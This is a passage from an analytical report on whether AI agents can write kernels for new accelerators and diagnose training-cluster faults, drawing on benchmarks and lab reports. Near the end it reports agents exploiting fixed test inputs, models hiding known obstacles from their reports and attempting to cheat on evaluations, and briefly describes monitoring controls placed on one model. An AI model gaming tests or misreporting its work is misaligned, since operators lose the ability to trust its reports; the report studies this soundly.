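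The second was Python's automatic memory cleanup, which started at different times on different accelerators. Each pause held up all the others. The team turned off the automatic trigger and scheduled the cleanup at fixed intervals on every accelerator.

With both fixes, average speed rose from 85% to 98% of the peak, so the same cluster did about 15% more training, a bigger gain than the 11% rise in effective use from April to July. But neither fault depended on the new accelerator, so both could have occurred on H100s. Megatron-LM, the open-source training software that Microsoft had adapted, already had an option for controlling the cleanup, so its developers evidently knew about the problem. The language models supplied general software knowledge that the team lacked and that does not go out of date when the chip changes.

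## Can agents program an accelerator that is newer than their training data?

By late 2026, agents could write fast code for a chip that barely appeared in their training data, as long as they had its manual, a working compiler and time on the machine. Without these, models tend to write code suited to an older chip, which often gives correct results but leaves much of the new hardware's speed unused. Nearly all the evidence is about kernels, which are much easier to test than a cluster.

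### Where an agent's knowledge comes from

An agent can learn about a chip from its training data, from documents it reads while working, or from trial runs on the hardware.

The first obstacle is that a model's training data ends at a cutoff date. *PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares these cutoffs with the dates when NVIDIA released each chip's instructions. The Blackwell instructions came out in January 2025, the same month as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released 13 months later. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have cutoffs in January and February 2026, so they could have learned from a year of Blackwell code, but not from any customer's experience with Vera Rubin, which first shipped in fall 2026.

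Some chips stay rare in public text even when they are no longer new. *KernelEvolve* (2025), on Meta's agent system for writing kernels, says that Meta's MTIA chips are largely absent from public training data. Public code for Huawei's Ascend chips is also far scarcer than for GPUs, according to *AscendCraft* (2026). The effect on generated code can be large. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, cites a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote a correct kernel within four tries for 92% of tasks in NVIDIA's CUDA, but for only 14% in Ascend's language.

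Documentation can supply what agents' training data lacks if the manufacturer publishes it and it matches the installed software version. Meta puts its internal MTIA documentation into a database that its agents search. *AIPC* (2026) reports that AMD, Huawei and Intel now publish "skills", which are instructions written for agents.

Trial runs require access to a machine and a compiler that supports the chip. Both can be hard to get when the chip is new. On Lablup's B200 cluster, for example, an agent could not have run even a correct Triton kernel, because the Triton compiler did not yet support the chip.

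### The same model on an old chip and a new one

*PTXBench* gives models the same five tasks on the H100 and the B200. The model writes CUDA code that includes PTX, the lowest-level NVIDIA language that programmers can use directly. It gets 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of notes on the chip and eight successive attempts, with error messages and timings after each. The benchmark separately checks whether the output is correct and whether the kernel runs the instructions specific to that chip generation.

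These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8, as shares of all attempts:

| Kernel | H100, correct | H100, correct and uses its special instructions | B200, correct | B200, correct and uses its special instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 95% | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| Attention, forward | 95% | 91% | 87% | 39% |
| Attention, forward, causal | 82% | 75% | 83% | 32% |
| Attention, backward | 90% | 79% | 92% | 10% |
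| Attention, backward, causal | 59% | 45% | 69% | 0% |

(The backward kernels calculate the corrections used in training. In causal attention, each word takes account only of earlier words.)

On three of the five tasks, the model wrote correct kernels slightly more often for the newer chip, the B200. But most of its B200 attention kernels used general-purpose instructions instead of the ones that make the chip fast, a problem that checking only the output would not have revealed.

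The chip's age explains only part of this. Blackwell is also harder to program at this level because it has more specialized units to coordinate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data ended just as NVIDIA released the Blackwell instructions, reached 89% of the speed of NVIDIA's library in matrix multiplication on the B200. Opus 4.8, whose training data could include another year of material on Blackwell, reached 101%.

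Newer models do better on Blackwell. In *AI as a Compiler* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote PTX for three NVIDIA generations and used the matrix instructions specific to each, including the B200's. It was translating existing Triton kernels, which is easier than writing kernels from scratch. Blackwell's instructions had also been public for 20 months by then, so Vera Rubin would now be a better test of unfamiliar hardware.

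*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on ordinary Arm processors, to which Arm has added instructions in stages. It scores the models' kernels by their speed relative to kernels that experts wrote for the same stage. Every model's score on the SVE2 vector instructions was within 6% of its score on their predecessor, SVE. The SME2 instructions require a different way of programming, in which results build up in two-dimensional tiles. Three of the five models fell to less than half their earlier score on SME2. GLM-5.3, which had the best score on SVE, fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

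Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.44 to 0.56, but with only six kernels the difference could be due to chance. On one matrix multiplication, it used the tiles and reached 94% of the expert's speed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used older vector code and reached 6%. The size of the change in programming style seems to matter a great deal.

An agent can write slower code when it has more instructions available. On an Apple M4, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.141 when it could use only Arm's old Neon instructions, and 0.085 when it could use all the available instructions. It often tried the new instructions, failed to get them working and ended up with plain code that was worse than its usual Neon code. None of its final kernels used the tile instructions that make matrix multiplication fast.

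### How much documentation helps

*JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how documentation affects a model's ability to program Google's TPU v6e (Trillium). Engineers write kernels for this chip in Pallas, a language rare in training data. Gemini 3 Flash had 144 attempts at each of 50 tasks, in chains of eight, and saw errors and timings along the way. Adding a hardware summary, a list of functions, code examples and rules raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%, and the number of tasks solved at least once from 32 to 48.

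Agents could not replace the manual with trial and error, because the compiler's error messages left out the rules they needed. For example, blocks of data must fit the chip's 8-by-128 layout. An agent that doesn't know this can change its code many times without getting closer to a working program.

Tschand and colleagues conclude that documentation matters more than a larger model, which holds for correctness but not clearly for speed. On five kernels, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro produced code 2.43 times as fast as the standard compiler's without documentation and 3.82 times as fast with it. Flash with documentation reached 1.59 times.

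A model may need to be given programming details even for a chip that its training data could have covered. *PTXBench* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on backward attention for the H100, whose special instructions NVIDIA had released 25 months before the model's cutoff. With only the chip's basic specifications, 26% of the model's attempts were correct, but none used these instructions. When code templates and rules for data layout and synchronization were added, 38.5% were correct and used them.

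Giving a model documentation does not always get it to use the new instructions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Arm's manual raised GPT-5.6 Luna's SME2 score from 0.083 to 0.130, mainly because the model went back to the older Neon instructions, which it used for 14 of 20 kernels instead of 7. A list of common mistakes doubled the original score, though 5 of the 20 kernels got slower. The manual brought no improvement on SVE, which is also older than SME2.

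Documents for the wrong software can make a model's code worse. *NPUEval* (Kalade and Schelle, 2025) tested models on 102 kernels for the neural processor in AMD laptops and gave some of them examples of good code. The examples helped most models use the chip's vector unit, but GPT-4.1's pass rate on the correctness tests fell from 72% to 59%. DeepSeek R1 also copied hints meant for a different compiler, which the installed compiler ignored without an error. In one kernel, the vector unit was busy 26% of the time, down from 47%.

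These scores are out of date, since the models are from early 2025 or before. The average across all kernels was around 10%, even with help, but better instructions would have raised it. *GEPA* (2025) used an early version of the same test and improved GPT-4o's average from 4% to 31% by repeatedly rewriting its prompt in response to errors. A silent mismatch between the manual and the compiler could still mislead a newer model, and is most likely in the first months after a chip's release, when the software changes often.

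### One kernel, step by step

Chun, of the cloud company Fluidstack, provides the most detailed record of agents learning to program a chip. In September 2026, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra spent 12 days on three kernels from Google's Gemma 4 12B language model. The kernels were for the RNGD, an accelerator from the Korean company FuriosaAI. The RNGD's programming language was recent and had little documentation.

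The agents first summarized the language's manual with 716 citations, checked each one, and corrected the 33 that did not fully support the summary. They then used small test programs to measure what the manual left out. In one test, the chip's two halves together loaded data only 1.47 times as fast as one half alone, so they must share a bottleneck. The agents also collected 141 rules about what the compiler accepts.

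One improvement to the largest kernel shows how they used this knowledge:

1. An agent examined the best version so far and found that it sent data to the chip's main memory and back three times.
2. Another agent wrote a version in which each half of the chip works on its own half of the data. The halves combine their results only once, at the end.
3. If the compiler refuses a kernel, an agent searches the rules for the exact error message. One rule, for example, says that the dimensions a sum runs over must come innermost in the data layout.
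4. On the device, the new version loaded only 390 to 450 bytes of weights per clock cycle. The old one had managed 554.
5. The agent rewrote it to load the weights in larger pieces, which raised the rate to between 519 and 533. That was still below the old rate, but the kernel now had less data to move back and forth.
6. The new version beat the old one over 11 pairs of runs, and the competition's official test then measured 234,468 cycles instead of 241,250, a gain of 2.8%.

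Many such steps, together with some larger redesigns, made the three kernels 9.3 times as fast on average. Because the original kernels were slow, this speedup is weaker evidence than the final run times, which were at most 25% longer than the time needed just to load each kernel's weights. The entry ranked seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard. Chun never ran the agents without their prepared notes, so the notes' contribution is unknown.

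Access to the chip was essential. For four versions of one kernel, the compiler's planned schedule implied gains of 7% to 14%, but none gained more than 2.7% on the device. Measuring speed was also hard because the same program could take quite different times on two runs. For one kernel, the typical difference between runs was 8.5% under the first version of the official test, three times the gain in the example.

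Halfway through, the organizers released a new version of the programming tools. The agents put each forbidden form back into a kernel, recompiled it and checked whether it still produced the same error. Of the 141 rules, 78 still held, 16 needed rewriting, 2 no longer applied and 45 could not be confirmed. The release had therefore changed 18 of the 96 rules that the agents could check, or 19%, even though the chip was the same. Agents are well suited to this kind of check, which is tedious for people.

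### Agents and human experts

Human experts are slow to get the most out of a new chip. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the H100's release in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach 37% of the chip's peak speed and another year to approach 85%.

Agents have since beaten expert code on Blackwell. In *AVO* (2026), an agent worked on attention for seven days without help. Its kernels were up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading expert version. Adapting them to a common variant of attention took another 30 minutes. This was two years after NVIDIA announced Blackwell, and the experts' kernels already existed, so the result is good evidence that agents can improve on expert work but weaker evidence that they would have written fast kernels before the experts did.

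*AccelOpt* comes closer to testing agents on an unfamiliar accelerator, because few optimization techniques had been published for Amazon's Trainium chips. Its agents got a programming guide but no expert advice on optimization. A planner uses the measurements to suggest a change, an executor writes the code, and a summarizer records what worked for the next round. In one matrix multiplication, the planner identified that the program rearranged the same block of data 16 times, and the executor moved that step out of the loop.

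Across 14 kernels, average speed rose from 49% to 61% of the peak on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. The system used open-weight models and matched the results of repeatedly sampling Claude Sonnet 4, at one twenty-sixth of the cost. For one kernel with several human versions, the agents reached 54.6% of the peak, compared with 52.7% for the best human version. Many of the starting kernels came from Amazon's compiler, so the agents did not have to produce a first working program themselves.

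Google's AlphaEvolve, which lets a language model propose program changes and keeps those that test well, has also optimized matrix multiplication and attention on TPUs. Google has not released the system, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on a new TPU.

A hiring test may be the fairest contest between people and models. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* says that since early 2024 Anthropic has asked more than 1,000 applicants to speed up a program for a simulated accelerator. The chip is fictional, so no applicant had worked with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that Anthropic has had to redesign the test three times because new versions of Claude kept outperforming the applicants. The models may still have had an advantage if any of the applicants' solutions were in their training data.

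*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that in a 2026 contest for B200 kernels, agents with human help wrote faster kernels than agents working alone. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) points out that this comparison does not isolate what the people contributed, which could have been their judgment or just the reference code they had selected.

A faster kernel may also make little difference to a whole program. If a kernel takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the program speeds up by

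1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes up a quarter of a program's running time and becomes five times as fast, the whole program becomes 1 / (0.75 + 0.05) = 1.25 times as fast. *Ask, Don't Equip* cites a test with production software in which kernels that were several times faster made the whole system at most 1.25 times as fast. Claude Fable 5.1 did better in Huang and colleagues' study, where its kernels made two language models 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast at reading a prompt on an Arm processor, but only 4% to 10% faster at writing their answers.

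### Old habits in changed software

Models also use outdated methods in tests with ordinary software libraries. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions, which still work but should be replaced with newer ones, 25% to 38% of the time. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) attributes this mainly to the age of the training data.

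Telling a model which library version to use doesn't reliably get it to write correct code for that version. In one test with 116 tasks, each for a particular library version, GPT-4o solved about 40% within ten tries. Later models solved 48% to 51% on a similar test. These models are now old, and current agents can run their code and read the installed library, which most of the tests did not allow.

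Looking things up can fail too. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the web but still used the wrong call to calculate a standard mathematical function in PyTorch, where the right call depended on the version. A model also has to follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, and *When LLMs Lag Behind* leaves open how far models do this.

Developers can replace deprecated calls after the model has written them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that this works but takes extra time and leaves the model's outdated knowledge in place. The paper instead studies retraining models to forget the old functions.

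An outdated habit is easiest to correct when it causes an error. In the *NPUEval* tests, DeepSeek V3 began nearly every program by loading a file that the installed software did not have. None of its first attempts passed, but 42% did after it saw the compiler's message once. A deprecated function produces at most a warning, and old GPU instructions on a B200 produce none. For agents, as for human experts, the most harmful habits are those that still seem to work. An agent therefore needs a measure of speed as well as correctness, such as the share of peak speed that *AccelOpt* uses.

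### Do these results apply to cluster faults?

The main objection is that kernels are unusually easy to test. A program can compare the output with a known answer and measure the running time in fractions of a second, so an agent can be wrong very often and still make progress. *AccelOpt* tries up to 144 new versions of a kernel in each of 16 rounds, or 2,304 versions. If each trial took an hour on a cluster, running that many one after another would take 96 days. A cluster fault may also not recur for days, and reproducing it can halt work on thousands of accelerators.

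The objection is strong, but the kernel tests are less exact than it implies. Most accept small numerical differences, and on very new hardware even the reference answer may be wrong, as with the attention code on Microsoft's cluster. Agents can also exploit a test. Chun's agents proposed kernels that relied on fixed values in the competition's test inputs. Chun accepted these at first, then banned them as cheating. The organizers changed the inputs, and 6 of the 10 shortcuts would have failed on the new ones.

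A more basic limit is that these studies used one chip, or even one processor core. Tschand and colleagues say that code for exchanging data between chips is even rarer in training data than ordinary Pallas code. An agent that can write an excellent kernel for a new TPU may still know very little about diagnosing a failure that stops 9,000 of them.

The kernel results should carry over best to cluster work that can also be tested quickly. An agent could tune the number of network queues on a GB300 cluster by changing it and timing a few training steps. It could write a decoder for Blackwell's new Xid codes and check it against NVIDIA's examples. Microsoft's agents refined their fault rules similarly, by testing them on past cases.

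The results are much weaker evidence about faults that an agent can't reproduce at will. The GB300's counter overflow, for example, appears only after 67 days, and neither the manual nor thousands of quick experiments would have revealed it sooner.

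## Can agents diagnose faults that have no history?

Agents can now find the cause of many faults without a matching past case, if the fault is of a familiar type and left evidence in the logs or measurements. On a broad test from October 2026, the best agents named the right component first in about 87% of cases. But that test covers web services, and there is much less evidence about training clusters or new kinds of fault.

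### Searching without past cases

An engineer who recognizes a fault can skip most of the diagnosis. When no past case matches, someone has to notice that something is wrong, choose what to measure, rule out possible causes and confirm the cause by changing something.

Faults are harder to notice on a new accelerator generation because nobody yet knows how the hardware normally behaves. Some checks need no history, though. The same calculation should give the same result twice, servers with equal work should take equal time, and the heat leaving in the coolant should match the power entering the rack. An agent can run these checks on every server continuously.

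The search can take far longer than the reading. Suppose one of 2,048 servers has a fault that stops the job about once a day, and nobody knows which one. The team can split the job into two half-size jobs, wait to see which one fails, and split that half again. Eleven splits are enough, because 2^11 = 2,048, but each takes a day on average, so the search takes about 11 days.

If an agent reads all the telemetry in ten minutes and narrows the suspects to eight servers, only three splits remain, and the search takes three days. The agent saves eight days, but making it ten times faster would save only another nine minutes. The example also assumes that the fault still occurs in smaller jobs, whereas the network problem on the GB300 cluster appeared only at 512 GPUs.

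Confirming the diagnosis also takes time, because an intermittent fault can go a while without recurring even if the team has removed the wrong server. The evidence would be stronger if the fault returned when the team put the server back, but few teams want to crash a large job on purpose.

### When the evidence is missing

An agent can read only what the machines record, and some GPU failures interrupt that recording. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) studies cases at a computing center in Göttingen, Germany, in which a server suddenly lost contact with a GPU. The GPU's temperature, power and clock speed often looked normal until it lost contact, and then some or all of its measurements stopped. The center's records for January 2025 to February 2026 include seven such incidents. In the five with complete telemetry, the main sign of trouble was the missing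 data.

It is less certain that these failures came without warning. The analysis used measurements taken ten minutes apart, so it could have missed a two-minute temperature spike. The researchers also dated each failure by the moment the data collapsed, so it is unsurprising that the GPU's measurements vanished at about the same time.

Gaps like these are easy to overlook because the monitoring software may keep reporting the server's other GPUs, and analysis programs often discard incomplete samples or fill in missing values. An agent that cleans its data this way could delete the only evidence of a fault. Bidollahkhani and colleagues treated missing measurements and slow responses from the monitoring system as signals, and got earlier warnings than from GPU measurements alone. All five incidents happened on two servers, so a server's history would have been a useful clue after its first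 failure, as it was with Meta's lemon nodes.

Other evidence never reaches the agent. The default bug report for Blackwell GPUs leaves out the physical state of the NVLink connections, and no log records a bent pin. An agent can ask a technician to inspect the connector, but only if it already suspects a problem there.

Manufacturers also keep their firmware secret, which matters most for repairs. The GB300 fault, for example, appeared after 67 days of continuous running. An agent with a fleet's restart times could have noticed that the failing GPUs had all been running for about that long and recommended restarting the others early. Without the source code, it would have had great trouble finding the counter that overflowed, and only NVIDIA could issue the fix.

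An agent may not have permission to test its ideas either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict controls that the company places on internal use of the model because it can break into well-protected systems. The controls include isolation, monitoring of all its tool use, and alerts to staff who can stop its work. An operator with similar worries might let an agent read a cluster's logs but not restart its switches, so a person would have to run the test that confirms a diagnosis.

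### Tests on recorded failures

Most tests of how well agents diagnose faults use web applications made of microservices, which are small programs that call one another. One faulty service can cause errors in many others, much as one slow GPU holds up a whole job. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 cases from eight public collections, including the well-known benchmarks OpenRCA and ITBench. In each case, the agent gets a list of components and telemetry from a period when something was wrong and from an earlier normal period, and has to name the component that caused the fault. Random guessing would be right 5.5% of the time.

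Bi and colleagues wanted to know whether specialized agents, whose developers had fixed part of the investigation in advance, do better than a general model left to itself. They gave the models three simple setups. In the first, the model got a prepared selection of the evidence in a single call. In the second, it could query the data in SQL, a database language. The third was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs its own analysis programs. The table shows how often the first answer was right.

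| Setup | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.9% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| SQL queries | 68.5% | 78.9% | 84.1% | not tested |
| Single call | 60.4% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 82.2% |
| Best specialized agent | 54.4% | 63.3% | not tested | not tested |

The best statistical method, which uses no language model, reached 38.9%. Stronger models were also more consistent. Over three attempts per case with Codex or SQL, Luna succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about a third of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Letting the models reason for longer added only two to four percentage points. Speed was not a problem, since Sol with SQL needed 45 seconds per case.

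One case helps explain why the simple setups did better. An online shop's inventory service had become unreachable, but it raised no errors because no requests were arriving. Codex wrote a program that compared every measurement before and during the fault. The error rate of the shopping-cart service had risen from 1.7% to 32.5%, and its log was full of refused connections to inventory. Codex then compared the logs of both services around when the fault began. Inventory had been answering requests until one second before the refusals started, so Codex named it as the cause after seven commands.

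A specialized agent blamed the cart because its built-in procedure for this kind of incident did not include reading the logs. Two of the statistical methods detected only increases in measurements, but inventory's requests had fallen to zero. They would have trouble with a vanished GPU for the same reason. Bi and colleagues examined only one case in this much detail, and they did not test whether a specialized agent improves when its fixed steps are removed.

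### How new were the faults?

Nobody told the agents what type of fault to look for, but the types were familiar. The faults came from deliberate tests, competitions and drills, and the 90 cases fall into ten classes. The agents knew when the trouble occurred, so the benchmark did not test whether they would notice it. Because the data were recordings, the agents could not confirm an answer by changing the system. SREGym and Microsoft's AIOpsLab use running applications, where an agent can also try a repair, but researchers create those faults too.

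The choice of cases probably makes the scores look better than they would on a new cluster. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and found 348 suitable, from which they drew the 90. They rejected 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but missing evidence is a normal part of working with new hardware. If an agent solved 87% of the suitable cases and none of those 56, its score would be

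0.87 × 348 / (348 + 56) ≈ 75%

Accuracy was also lower when a whole machine was faulty, the closest equivalent to a bad node. With Luna and DeepSeek, Codex averaged 81.4% on faulty services but 63.6% on faulty machines, though only 11 cases involved faulty machines. The median case was about as hard as choosing among 29 equally likely suspects, far fewer than the 2,000 servers in a large cluster.

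An agent can also name the right cause by guessing. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on replayed snapshots of cloud faults and checked their evidence as well as their answers. The highest scores were 78% on one application and 68% on another. GPT-5, now an old model, named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second. Guessing from what usually goes wrong works fairly well on familiar faults, but on a new kind of fault it would tend to produce a familiar cause that is wrong.

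Real bugs test whether agents can diagnose unfamiliar faults better than deliberately created ones do. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) collects real failures from widely used distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). The agent has to find the exact blocks of code that caused each failure, a task for which engineers rarely have a test that reproduces the problem. Current agents had trouble finding the precise cause, especially when the evidence was weak or the fault involved several components. These bugs were new to the engineers who first encountered them, but developers have since fixed them, and newer models may have seen the fixes in training.

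*Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and Yous, 2026) describes the published test closest to a GPU cluster. The researchers caused failures in a system that serves a language model on GPUs and found that existing root-cause tools did not transfer from ordinary web services. They tested conventional tools, so the result is little evidence about agents, but it is a reason not to assume that an 87% score on web services would hold on a training cluster.

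### OpenAI's tests on its own bugs

OpenAI has tested its models on problems that were new to its own staff when they occurred. The first such test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, had 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI gave the model the code and records from the run and graded a single diagnosis of each problem as right or wrong. The models it tested in 2025 solved fewer than one in ten.

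OpenAI replaced the test when it released GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, after a review found that some problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. The early scores understate what the models could do, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Even if half the problems had been unsolvable, the models would have solved fewer than a fifth of the rest.

GPT-6 Astra was evaluated on the replacement test instead, which contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Another six tasks, which may be included in the 41, require rediscovering bad behavior in a model or a flawed training environment without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of 41. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%.

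OpenAI describes this as a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had improved on GPT-5.5. The earlier scores of under 10% are not directly comparable with the 78%, because the newer test includes bugs that took only hours to fix and the older one included problems that no model could have solved.

Astra's score was still below the level that OpenAI associates with "High" ability in AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did reach the High category in November. That category covers more than debugging, so reaching it does not imply any particular score on the 41 bugs.

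The test is good evidence that agents can investigate problems that have no written solution available, because the bugs were internal to OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about hardware, because OpenAI describes the work as searching large codebases and inspecting experiments, which is closer to finding the PyTorch bug in the GPT-4.5 run than to finding a bad cable. Finding software bugs would still be useful on new accelerators, where it is often unclear whether the chip or the code is at fault.

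### Agents on real training runs

Laboratories have described using agents on real training runs but have published few measurements of the benefit. In February 2026, OpenAI said its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training. This shows that engineers found the agent useful enough to use, but not how many hours of downtime it prevented.

According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model, from fairly loose instructions. Post-training follows pretraining and teaches a model to carry out tasks well. The instructions covered the training settings, the choice of GPUs, the launch scripts and how to verify the run. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

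Running a training job from start to finish is a larger task than finding one bug. But Shi's comparison is a judgment, and a run may have succeeded without an unfamiliar hardware fault occurring. The Decoder also reports that Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's set of research tasks, which includes debugging and writing kernels. The score measures ability on test tasks, while a cluster's downtime also depends on access, spare parts and waiting.

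In one of OpenAI's training tests, the agent gets a single H100 and must make a small language model train faster. OpenAI says that doing well on this test does not demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

The tools behind the best-documented gains at Meta and Google are ordinary programs rather than agents. The closest thing to a measured benefit from agents is still the shorter diagnosis time that *ARGUS* reports from early trials. A better study would randomly assign similar incidents to engineers with and without an agent and compare how long it took to get the job running normally again.

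Such a study should also check how honestly agents report what they could not do. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "Blocker Deception". On a cluster, the obstacle might be a missing log from one rack. An engineer who did not know the log was missing could wrongly rule out that rack as the source of the fault.

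In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, and did so especially often on an impossible task. Diagnosing a fault that has left no evidence is also impossible if the agent has to name a cause. Operators can reduce the incentive to cheat by accepting "unknown" as an answer and asking the agent which missing measurement would identify the cause.

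### Can agents learn on the job?

An engineer who spends a year with a cluster usually gets better at running it. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while it works, so its built-in knowledge doesn't grow with each repair. Written notes may be a poor substitute for experience, because an engineer often can't explain what made a cable look suspicious, and even a good note helps only if the agent recognizes that it applies. On this view, agents will always be beginners on any system newer than their training data.

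An agent doesn't have to keep its experience in its parameters. It can search old logs, read notes on every solved case and run rules that other agents have written. *SIGMA* describes quickly turning unknown faults into known patterns as a design goal. Once a rule has passed its tests, every copy of the agent can use it immediately, while each new engineer has to learn it separately.

Sharing failure records matters most for rare faults. The 2,000-server cluster in the opening example would need about 200 days to collect ten cases of a fault that makes up 1% of failures, but ten such clusters that shared their records would need only about 20 days.

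That gain depends on companies being willing to share, and operators often treat their logs as confidential. Copies of the same model working for competing companies would not see each other's notes. Even shared statistics may mislead, because failure rates differ so much between sites. Human engineers could use a shared collection of cases too, although an agent can search thousands of them during every incident.

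How an agent uses past cases also affects whether they help. The specialized agents that Bi and colleagues tested contained written expertise, but their programs forced them to follow it even when it did not fit the case. Bi and colleagues suggest offering such procedures as optional guidance. They also describe OpsHarness, which adds lessons from labeled past incidents to a general agent. This is a direct attempt at learning on the job without retraining, but the incidents come from the same system, so it doesn't test what happens after a hardware change.

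Notes also go out of date. When Chun's agents rechecked their rules for a new accelerator's compiler, they found that one software release had changed 19% of the rules they could test. If every release did the same, 0.81^3 ≈ 53% of the original rules would still hold after three releases. Agents can recheck rules themselves when a test takes seconds, as it did for the compiler, but a rule about a fault that appears once in two months is much harder to recheck.

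The greatest danger of agents sharing lessons instantly is that a lesson may be wrong. Suppose a GB300 fails after 67 days, a technician replaces it, and an agent records replacement as the fix. The new GPU then runs without trouble for another 67 days, which seems to confirm the note. Meanwhile, other copies of the agent could order replacements for healthy GPUs across the fleet. An engineer could make the same mistake, but it would probably spread more slowly and more colleagues would question it.

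Microsoft's agents test each new rule on other past cases, but a fault that has occurred only once has no other cases to test on. A note about a first case should therefore include the evidence, the alternatives the agent ruled out and a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong. Other copies of the agent can then treat the diagnosis as a suspicion until a second case or a deliberate test supports it.

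An agent also has to remember what it has learned during a long investigation. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated a new instruction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of both. In a search that lasts several days, an agent that forgot an early constraint could test a server the team had already ruled out, or restart one the team had asked it to leave alone.

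The argument about learning on the job is strongest for skills that nobody has managed to write down or measure, and for faults too rare to test a rule on. It is much weaker for faults that recur and leave a clear trace, because a tested rule can then replace experience. Agents can also improve in a way that engineers can't, because a company can replace the underlying model. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks apart, so this can happen several times within one accelerator generation. In Bi and colleagues' tests, replacing Luna with Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points when the model could investigate for itself. The new model has no more experience of the cluster than the old one, but it can read all the notes the old one left.
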